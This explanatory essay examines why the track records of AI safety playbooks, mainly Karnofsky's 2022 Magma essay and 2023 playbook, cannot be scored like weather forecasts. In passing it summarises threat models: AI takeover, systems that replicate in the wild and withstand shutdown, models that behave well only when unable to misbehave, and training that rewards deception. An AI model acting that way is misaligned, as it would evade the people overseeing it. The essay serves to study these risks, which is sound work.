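# Why the track records of AI safety playbooks resist statistical calibration

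## AI safety playbooks, track records and calibration

An AI safety playbook is a published set of recommended actions for reducing the risks from artificial intelligence, and it doesn't claim to be a complete plan. The advice is mostly for AI companies, governments and researchers, and covers what they should do before and during the arrival of very powerful systems. Checklists also count, such as the one Sam Bowman wrote for AI developers in 2024. Several playbooks date from 2022 and 2023, a long time ago in this field, so anyone who wants to act on them today has reason to ask how good their authors' judgement has proved.

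An author's track record consists of the claims that have resolved, meaning they can now be judged true or false, and the verdict on each. Statisticians have a well-developed test for forecasters' track records called calibration, which compares the probabilities a forecaster states with how often the events happen. The test works very well for some forecasters but mostly does not work for playbooks.

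Playbook authors are preparing for transformative AI, a term from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky conceded that even this definition leaves plenty of room for judgement, and his colleague Muehlhauser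 later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who saw the short definition misunderstood it.

### A plan and a playbook

Karnofsky (2023) gives the fullest explanation of the word "playbook" in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, posted on 6 June 2023. People kept asking him for the plan to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). He thought "plan" was the wrong word because a plan suits a situation like founding a company, where doing nothing guarantees failure and the founder has to hit several particular goals. Karnofsky saw a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising new insights. He instead offered a set of plays, each of which helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes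 very well. Each play can help even when people neglect the others, so the failure of one does not refute the playbook.

He claimed no originality, crediting conversations with the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman in particular and noting that others had already used the term in private documents. Even so, Wiblin and Harris (2023) presented the text as his "4-part playbook" in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a podcast interview from that July.

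The first part is alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Karnofsky thought the first systems of roughly human ability might be fairly easy to align, in which case modest progress could determine whether they are aligned. One example of such progress is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human can judge their work more accurately. Another is a single convincing demonstration of a system that behaves well only while it lacks the chance to misbehave. A bigger success, which he did not expect soon, would be a technique that still works on systems far beyond human ability and is cheap enough for any company to adopt.

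Karnofsky imagined standards and monitoring starting modestly. Someone writes an imperfect, voluntary standard. Under it, a company may not deploy an AI that seems able to replicate itself in the wild, or scale up much further, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Several leading companies sign up, and those that don't start to lose reputation and staff. In the ambitious version, governments hire the people who built these standards and copy their frameworks. The United States, perhaps with others, then enforces the rules abroad by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Karnofsky accepted that companies could game any plausible standard, but thought it would still change their behaviour. He took more seriously the worry that standards would slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

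The third play is a successful but careful AI company. Such a company could fund alignment work, establish practices that competitors copy, and give safety-minded people experience and standing, without releasing anything more advanced than its rivals have. With a lead of several months, it could use its own AI systems for alignment research. Karnofsky called this the trickiest item on his list and the one with the most potential for harm, because outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a company's leadership deserves trust. He disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

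Information security, the last of the four, means preventing the theft of powerful AI systems, including by states. He believed a small number of very good security people could make theft difficult and unreliable. He mostly gave up on describing a big win in this area, except for a case he found somewhat far-fetched, in which someone builds an environment secure enough to contain misaligned systems more capable than humans.

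### The 2022 essay and nearcasting

Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had written something closer to an engineering manual. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) follows a fictional company called Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year by training a system on human feedback across many tasks. Magma also has between six months and two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. It must weigh the risk of deploying a misaligned AI against the risk that a less careful company will deploy instead if it holds back.

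Much of the essay is an inventory. Karnofsky lists the properties Magma should want in its systems, such as honesty and a willingness to let humans alter them or shut them down. He goes through four areas of work:

- rewarding the right behaviour during training, without rewarding successful deception by mistake;
- making sure that good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training;
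- closing the security holes and human weaknesses that a misaligned system could exploit;
- testing constantly whether any of this is working, and using bad results to argue for a general slowdown.

He then adds tools that could help with all of it: reading a system's internal state, limiting what some systems can do, and having AI systems check one another. By his own account, the essay relies heavily on conversations with Christiano, Shulman and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He stays vague about the overall odds, writing that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

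The Magma story is an example of nearcasting, a term Karnofsky (2022) introduced in *AI strategy nearcasting* a few days before the essay. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, which usually also means soon. He modelled the word on "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election held today. A nearcast does not predict when transformative AI will arrive, so the fact that no real Magma had built it by the end of 2023 is not evidence for or against the essay. Karnofsky hoped that people who repeated the exercise over the years would learn from how their conclusions changed, though he would not call this a good feedback loop. He expected any nearcast to look silly in places with hindsight. He also opposed putting much weight on the track record of a particular kind of thinking,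 mainly because such records tend to be inconclusive.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability she states, the events she gave that probability happen that often. The *Glossary of terms* of Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's own institution, counts a person as well calibrated if the predictions she makes with 30% confidence come true about 30% of the time. To check calibration, a statistician groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. The table does this for 100 invented daily forecasts of rain.

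| Stated probability of rain | Number of forecasts | Days on which it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All forecasts | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The first three rows match exactly. In the fourth, the forecaster was overconfident, since it rained on only 80% of the days when she forecast a 90% chance of rain.

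The Brier score puts the whole performance into one number. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who forecasts 50% every day scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. The forecaster in the table scores 0.154.

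In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration. It is the average squared gap between each row's stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the row's number of forecasts. Despite its name, lower is better, and zero is perfect. Only the last row of the table contributes, and the term is 0.002. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between each row's observed frequency and the overall frequency of 40%, weighted the same way. Here it is 0.088, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It equals the overall frequency times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and is largest when rain and no rain are equally common. The sum, 0.002 − 0.088 + 0.24, gives back 0.154.

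A second forecaster knows only that it rains on 40% of days, so she says "40%" every morning. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a person a base rate judge. All her forecasts fall into one row, where the observed frequency is also 40%, so her reliability term is zero. She is better calibrated than the forecaster in the table, but her forecasts don't help anyone pick a dry day. Her resolution is also zero, so her Brier score is the full 0.24.

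Good calibration is therefore only limited evidence of a forecaster's skill, and it is easier to add afterwards than resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, who have written on forecast verification, point out that a statistical correction can always repair reliability, another term for calibration. A user who knows that events this forecaster rates at 90% happen 80% of the time can read 90% as 80%. No such correction improves resolution, because relabelling the base rate judge's forecasts still leaves every day with the same forecast.

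### What the test requires

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters there could give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million forecasts of the chance of rain, made over two years by the US National Weather Service and two private companies. The US government's Weather Prediction Center publishes monthly charts of its own Brier scores.

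Even a much smaller set of weather forecasts can reveal specific faults. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) examined one broadcaster's forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months, a total of about 169,000 according to Bickel and colleagues. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% or above 90% were not. Overall, the broadcaster predicted too much rain, especially from April to September.

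All of this requires forecasters to state specific probabilities. Forecasts such as "rain is a real possibility" or "at least 10%" cannot be placed in any row of the table.

The test also needs many resolved cases. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten independent events, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time. About 15% of the time, five or fewer will happen, and she will look badly overconfident. With a thousand such forecasts, the observed frequency will usually be within three percentage points of 70%. The cases should also be similar. Merkle and Hartman note that the usual ways of splitting the Brier score assume repeated forecasts of the same sort of event, such as whether it will rain. They had to extend the method for a four-year tournament with hundreds of questions on subjects from elections to epidemics.

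Enough of the cases must also be independent. A single storm can decide the outcome at dozens of weather stations, and a forecaster who misjudges it is wrong dozens of times for one reason. Thirteen million forecasts therefore contain much less information than thirteen million independent ones would. But two years of weather across a continent include many separate storms, so the forecasts still contain plenty of information.

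Finally, calibration can only be measured once the outcomes are known. A forecast of rain tomorrow can be checked by the day after. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Unless it arrives sooner, nobody can score that forecast until 2036, and either way it will provide only one data point.

The calibration of AI safety playbooks is hard to assess statistically. Their authors seldom attach probabilities to what they recommend, and few of their claims have been shown to be true or false. They also rely on many of the same people and arguments, and much of their advice is for a period that may not have begun.

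## Why advice cannot be scored like a forecast

The next day's weather shows whether a forecast of rain was right, but it is much weaker evidence of whether "take an umbrella" was good advice. An instruction is neither true nor false, and this one can be good even if the day stays dry, provided that rain was likely enough and the umbrella light enough. Most of a playbook consists of such instructions: fund alignment research, write a standard, hire good security people.

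Advice does have a value, which is the expected difference between following it and not following it, given what people knew at the time. For a simple precaution:

Value = (reduction in the chance of the loss × size of the loss) − cost

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and removes a 5% chance of losing $100. The expected loss without it is $5, so taking the precaution saves $4 on average. In 95% of cases the loss would not have happened anyway, and the person who took the precaution is $1 worse off. In the other 5% she is $99 better off. She can't tell which case she is in, because she sees no loss in either.

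This precaution is worth buying whenever the risk is above 1%. An adviser who said 5% when the evidence supported only 0.5% gave bad advice, but the outcome will provide little evidence of the error. If nobody takes the precaution and nothing happens, that favours 0.5% over 5% by only about 1.05 to 1 (0.995 to 0.95). AI safety playbooks address a far larger loss, so their advice could be worth following at far lower probabilities, where an uneventful result would be even weaker evidence.

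### Judging decisions by their results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, and people often show it even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said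 no, although all seven had shown the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was large, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who thought outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

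Baron and Hershey's last experiment comes closest to the decision whether to trust a playbook's author. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, and makes less sense after a red card. So a classmate who switched after losing the first draw had decided better than one who switched after winning it. But when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let her choose again and 1 became less willing. When she lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

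Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be informative. A bad result is a reasonable hint of bad thinking when a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and the results of a long run of similar decisions reveal something about the odds. Playbooks don't provide a long run of similar decisions. They do include the reasons for their advice, which a grader can examine directly, but they mostly leave out the odds, so a grader will be tempted to go by the result.

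### Four claims behind one piece of advice

Although advice is neither true nor false, it rests on claims that are. Karnofsky's play on standards and monitoring needs four kinds.

| Kind of claim | For standards and monitoring | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstance | Evaluators can measure dangerous capabilities in time | Test results; whether they came in time only becomes clear once the danger has appeared |
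| Adoption | Companies accept rules tied to the measurements, and keep them | Public commitments and open withdrawals; quiet breaches only if someone reveals them |
| Effect | The rules change what companies do when a test finds danger | What companies do, but not what they would have done without the rules |
| Outcome | The chance of a catastrophe falls | Whether a catastrophe happens, but never the chance itself |

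Adoption is therefore the easiest to observe directly. Effect and outcome both involve a comparison with a world that nobody gets to see.

The table uses a grader's wording, which doesn't quite match Karnofsky's. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* does not state that anyone can measure dangerous capabilities in time. Karnofsky imagines a standard concerning an AI's ability to replicate in the wild, and he gives a specific test for that ability. The test is whether the AI could plausibly make thousands of copies of itself, with tens of millions of dollars at their disposal, and withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. He assumes that an auditor, or the company through its own tests, can judge this.

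He claimed less about adoption than the table suggests. He found it plausible that the first companies to sign would draw in others, as happened with farm animal welfare. But in this modest version of success, a company can abandon the standard, and the only consequence is that it must disclose having done so. A grader who marked him wrong because a company later dropped its rules would be scoring a prediction he didn't make.

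He was more definite about the effect of such a standard. He thought it would bring major benefits, if only because it would give leading companies reason to move more carefully and put more effort into alignment. This claim is broader than the one in the table, since a company could put more effort into alignment and still release a model that had failed a test.

On outcome, Karnofsky writes that a small success could "nontrivially improve our odds", but doesn't indicate by how much. A comment from Carl Shulman, which Karnofsky quotes in a footnote and calls reasonable, shows why effect and outcome should be judged separately. If the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold or more each year, a company that ignores the rules and has one-sixteenth of the resources can produce the same danger within one to two years. The rules could therefore slow every company that signed them and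 still delay the danger only briefly. Shulman thought extra months were worthwhile because researchers might use them to solve alignment, but then the outcome would also depend on that research.

### What goes missing without probabilities

Karnofsky puts no probability on any of these claims. The only probability in the playbook is for a different claim, that AI systems will quickly become very powerful relative to their supervisors, and he says only that he had seen no reason to go above 50%. Elsewhere he uses words such as "plausible". Open Philanthropy met the same problem when it tried to learn from old long-range forecasts, which used words such as "possibly" and "likely" that could have meant almost any probability.

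Karnofsky remarked that other companies would plausibly join once several had signed. If they did join, his Brier score is 0.64 if he meant 20% and 0.09 if he meant 70%. If they did not, the scores are 0.04 and 0.49. His score therefore depends largely on which probability the grader guesses he meant. Some researchers have proposed a method for inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but Open Philanthropy wanted further validation before relying on it.

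Without stated probabilities, readers also cannot tell how much a failure should surprise an author. Suppose two authors publish the same advice, which is to adopt certain standards. The first gives the circumstance claim 70%, adoption 70% if the circumstance holds, and effect 70% if both hold. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so he expects at least one to fail roughly two times in three. He can still consistently recommend the standards, because the work they require is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe. The second author gives each step 90%, which puts the chance of all three at about 73%. If adoption fails, she should change her mind much more than he should.

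### Asking the authors afterwards

If the authors were asked now what probabilities they had in mind in 2022 or 2023, hindsight bias could distort their answers, because people tend to see an event as more predictable once they know that it happened.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic hindsight experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about a historical event or a psychotherapy case and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. That outcome varied by group, so most of these students were told something false. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability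 of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, which is roughly what a grader would ask a playbook author to do. The average gain was still 9.2 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, repeated this second experiment with 890 participants, so the bias probably applies here, though its size is less certain than the original figures suggest.

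Unlike those experiments, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people who had earlier forecasts to remember. Before Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, students gave probabilities for 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to give the same numbers again, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. For events they believed had happened, 67% of the students tended to remember too high a probability after two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with only 51% of students showing it after the longer interval, about what chance would produce.

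Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers, in percentage points:

Event believed to have happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

Event believed not to have happened: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

On these lines, a student who originally said 50% would remember about 72% if the event happened and about 38% if it did not. The student's Brier score would improve from 0.25 to about 0.08 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so someone with no idea what would happen would look like a fairly skilled forecaster.

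The researchers could detect this only because they had the original numbers. A CIA chapter on hindsight (1999) describes the same obstacle in intelligence work, where checking an analyst's memory requires a numerical estimate and a clear outcome, and the agency's estimates seldom came with both. The chapter also describes an experiment in which participants who had learned about the bias tried to compensate for it and failed. The chapter's author expected professionals to do worse than students, because their careers and self-esteem depend on having been right.

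Asking authors only about claims that are still open may not help much. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people's memories of their estimates also shifted when they learned the true values of other things in the same domain. Anyone who wrote a playbook in 2022 has learned a great deal about AI since. An interview could still clear up what an author meant by a phrase, but a dated draft or email from the time would be much better evidence of the odds the author had in mind.

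### The case for vague advice

An author may have good reasons to stay vague. Open Philanthropy notes that turning a loose expectation into a precise forecast can take substantial skill and effort, and it considers publishing the loose version a legitimate way to show what one expects, even though nobody may ever be able to judge it. Karnofsky also wanted people to try several plays, chosen largely by personal fit, and do more of whatever worked. A detailed instruction from June 2023, tied to a particular test, would have left them less room to adapt. He also defended looseness in the standards themselves, arguing that even a "squishy" rule could mean bad publicity and unhappy employees for a company that releases a model it can't show to be safe.

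The training organisation BlueDot, by contrast, calls many AI safety plans "hopelessly vague" and wants a plan to set out who does what, when, how and why, partly so that people can tell whether they have anything to contribute. It would also like plans to show early on whether they are working. That is fair to ask of a plan, but Karnofsky had explicitly declined to offer one.

Vagueness makes a claim harder to grade. Open Philanthropy's collection of old forecasts includes one from 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Karnofsky's "several top AI labs" and "strong assurances" are more like the weather example. A grader can still score a vague claim if every reasonable reading gives the same answer, but keeping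 only those claims leaves her with fewer, and probably easier, claims. To score the rest, she has to choose a reading of each after she knows what happened.

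## One history and no repeat runs

Suppose a playbook's author had attached a probability to every claim. Readers still could not observe the thing they most want to know, which is whether following the advice made a catastrophe less likely. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A playbook's effect is the difference between what happens when people follow it and what would have happened if they had not.
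2. Only one of those histories takes place.
3. So nobody ever observes the effect.

Statisticians know this problem well. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from a "unit" u, such as a person, a household or a plot of land, which could receive either a treatment t or a control c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between two results:

Effect of t on u = Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

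Here Y(u, t) is the result if the unit gets the treatment, and Y(u, c) is the result if it gets the control. Nobody can observe both for the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a child takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic course. Her teachers will never know what she would have scored after a year on the standard course. With a playbook, the unit is the whole world and the result is whether a catastrophe happens.

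Holland also points out that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Karnofsky's playbook might do a lot of good compared with a world where AI companies take no precautions, but very little compared with one where they follow another sensible checklist. Two people who disagree about whether it helped may have different alternatives in mind.

He describes two ways round the problem. One is to assume that two units are alike, or that one unit stays the same over time. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room was dark a second earlier and would presumably have stayed dark. She could be less sure if the light had been flickering on its own. AI researchers can use this method on parts of a playbook by taking two copies of the same model, training one with a new alignment technique, and comparing the results, although they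 have to assume that far more capable systems would respond the same way. They can't do this with the arrival of transformative AI, because nobody can put the world back as it was and try different advice.

The other way is to estimate the average effect over many units, some treated and some not, rather than the effect in any single case. Medical trials do this, but the method requires many units and there is only one world to observe.

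### What a single outcome can show

An observer can still learn something from how history turns out. Suppose that everyone follows a playbook, and that she thinks it equally likely that the advice is sound or useless. If it is sound, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95%. If it is useless, the chance is 85%. These numbers are invented, but they give the advice a lot of credit, since sound advice removes two-thirds of the danger. Bayes' rule then gives her new degree of belief that the advice was sound:

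After no catastrophe: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 53%

After a catastrophe: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 25%

A good outcome barely changes her confidence in the advice, because she expected one whether the advice was sound or useless. She would need to see 27 histories in a row without a catastrophe to become 95% confident that it was sound. She would learn more from a catastrophe, which is three times as likely under useless advice as under sound advice, but she would still see a one-in-four chance that the advice was sound.

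How much she learns from a good outcome depends on how dangerous she thought the situation was. The next table covers Karnofsky's range for the Magma scenario, from 10% to 90%. It assumes that sound advice halves the danger and that she again starts at 50%.

| Chance of catastrophe if the advice is useless | Chance if it is sound | Belief that it was sound, after no catastrophe | Belief that it was sound, after a catastrophe |
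|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 85% | 33% |

A pessimist who lives through the arrival of transformative AI should therefore give the playbook much more credit than an optimist does, and the outcome won't settle which of them was right about the danger. Someone who thought dangers of 10% and 90% equally likely should take survival as better evidence that the warnings were exaggerated than that the precautions worked. She would end up 74% confident that the danger had been low and 60% confident that the advice was sound.

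A catastrophe might leave nobody to make the calculation. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that kill all observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts, because no one can find such a disaster in their own past. If they are right, even the small rise from 50% to 53% may be too large. But the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record doesn't have this selection bias. Whichever view is correct, if the catastrophe is human extinction, only people who have avoided it can grade a playbook.

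### Advice that changes its own result

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so a forecaster's score for rain is the same whether or not people listen to her. But a playbook's author is trying to change the outcome he warns about. Suppose he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% if companies ignore his advice and 10% if they follow it. They follow it and nothing happens, which was the likely result. He now looks like an alarmist to a reader who remembers only the 30%. Even if he published both numbers, only the 10% can be scored, because the companies didn't ignore his advice.

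If everyone ignores the playbook, the outcome contains no information about whether the advice would have worked. A catastrophe is then equally likely whether the advice was sound or useless, so the observer from the last example still gives the advice a 50% chance of being sound. She may learn that the danger was real, and the author may feel vindicated, even though the advice was never tested.

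Most likely, companies adopt some of the plays, drop others and carry out a few in name only. Outsiders then can't always tell which parts of the playbook were actually tried.

Advice can also change what people record. If companies adopt Karnofsky's play on monitoring, their auditors will probably find more failures than anyone would have found otherwise, so AI will look more dangerous than if the companies had not taken the precaution. Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is also the best available test of an objection to the single-history argument.

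### Many countries, one pandemic

One objection is that a single history contains many separate cases. Companies and countries choose different precautions, so an analyst could compare those that took the advice with those that did not, much as a medical researcher compares treated and untreated patients.

The Global Health Security Index gave analysts an unusually good chance to test scores against outcomes. The index is in effect a checklist of epidemic preparedness that scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. It covers six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning social and political conditions that make a country more vulnerable. It came out in October 2019, and within months a single new virus had reached almost every country in the index. No AI safety playbook is likely to get such a test,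 with numerical scores fixed in advance, well over a hundred units and an outcome that arrives almost at once.

The early results counted against the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, expected countries with higher scores to have fewer deaths per million, but found a weak correlation of 0.31 in the opposite direction. A second measure of preparedness, used by the World Health Organization (WHO), did no better, at 0.37. The introduction to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* describes the pandemic as a real-life test of the index and says most published checks found that the index had failed it.

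Whether countries with higher preparedness scores appeared to fare better against COVID-19 depended on when the analyst looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its COVID-19 death rate was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation. By July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction one would expect if preparedness reduced deaths. All three comparisons used the same scores from 2019.

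The answer also depended on how the analyst counted deaths. A country with good laboratories and death registration records more of its COVID-19 deaths, and those same systems raise its preparedness score. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people. Both effects make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, as estimated for 2020 and 2021 by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if each age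 group had died at the same rate as in the United States. A country with 12,000 excess deaths where American rates imply 10,000 would have a ratio of 1.2.

Correcting for age changed the correlation between excess deaths and the index from 0.11 to −0.39. Ledesma and colleagues then allowed for national income and found that each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, compiled after the pandemic had begun, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

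A later analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, helps to separate the effects of the two corrections. It compares death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case. In the reported data, a score ten points higher was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. The same difference in score was associated with a rate 7% lower after adjusting for missing data, and 10% lower after also adjusting for age. Only the last result is close to statistically significant.

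So the index may have been a reasonable guide, but the association disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the IHME estimates with ones from the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries scoring below 40, the IHME's death estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues give a fair reason to prefer the IHME's estimates, since the other two seem to rely more on official counts, which miss many deaths in poor countries. In Zambia, a postmortem study put the true number of deaths at ten times the reported number. But all three groups had to use statistical models for most of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia because direct counts did not exist, so the verdict on the index depends heavily on how each group estimated unrecorded deaths.

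Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, so they set a stricter significance threshold, a p-value of 0.0009. After adjusting for income, their main result had a p-value of 0.0015, which missed that threshold. Their statement that the analysis "confirms the expected relationship" between preparedness and deaths is stronger than their own checks support. Several of them also worked at institutions that help produce the index, which is another reason for caution.

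For anyone interested in advice, the details are more discouraging than the overall score. The only category that kept its link with lower mortality under all three sets of death estimates was the risk environment, which includes government effectiveness and social inequality. A health ministry can't adopt an effective government the way it might adopt an emergency plan. The items closest to playbook advice did less well. Emergency planning had a modest association with lower mortality, and rehearsing the plans had none that Ledesma and colleagues could distinguish from chance. The United States had the highest score of any country, but its mortality ratio was only the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to states acting on their own, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. The index measured the resources the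 country had available, but the result also depended on how people used them.

The analysis covered 183 countries but only one pandemic. Different preparations might have worked better against a virus that mainly killed children or that spread through water.

### Why AI companies offer less

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, which seriously limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. They also use similar methods, hire from one another and read the same research. If those methods contain an unnoticed flaw, it is likely to be in all their systems, including those of companies that followed every instruction in the playbook.

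A bigger difference is that AI companies would all share one outcome, so an analyst couldn't compare them by their results. In the pandemic, each country had its own death toll, and an analyst could compare New Zealand's with America's. But if a careless company loses control of a powerful AI system, its careful competitors suffer the same catastrophe. If the careful ones prevent it, perhaps by persuading a government to step in, the careless one benefits too.

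Some smaller outcomes occur at individual companies, such as the theft of a model or the release of a system that had failed a safety test. But companies choose whether to take precautions, and those in the most danger may have the most reason to. Suppose a leading company faces a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and good advice cuts that to 10%. A company well behind the frontier faces a 4% chance and ignores the advice. Over time, companies like the first will have two and a half times as many incidents as companies like the second, and an analyst who only counts incidents will conclude that the advice does harm. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, but nobody can do that with AI companies' security policies. Adjusting statistically for how dangerous each company's work is would require a measure of danger that everyone accepts.

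### Learning from a single case

Organisations often have to learn from events that have happened only once or have only nearly happened. Nuclear operators and airlines can't wait for a large sample of disasters, so they investigate the few they have in great detail. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations do this, and is the best answer to the view that a single history teaches nothing.

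March and colleagues describe three ways to learn more from scarce experience. People can record many aspects of an event instead of only its result. They can interpret it in several ways, so that they don't settle too early on one story. And they can study events that did not happen, including near misses and imagined histories in which some detail went differently.

A fuller record of an event can provide much stronger evidence than its outcome. Suppose a company tests a new model, finds a dangerous ability and delays the release. An investigator wants to know whether a safety standard caused the delay or the company would have waited anyway because the product wasn't ready. She starts out 50% confident that the standard was the cause. She thinks there is a 60% chance that someone mentioned the standard in an email before the decision if it caused the delay, and a 5% chance if it didn't.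 Finding such an email would raise her confidence to about 92%, while finding none after a proper search would lower it to about 30%. In the earlier example, the absence of a catastrophe changed the observer's confidence by three percentage points.

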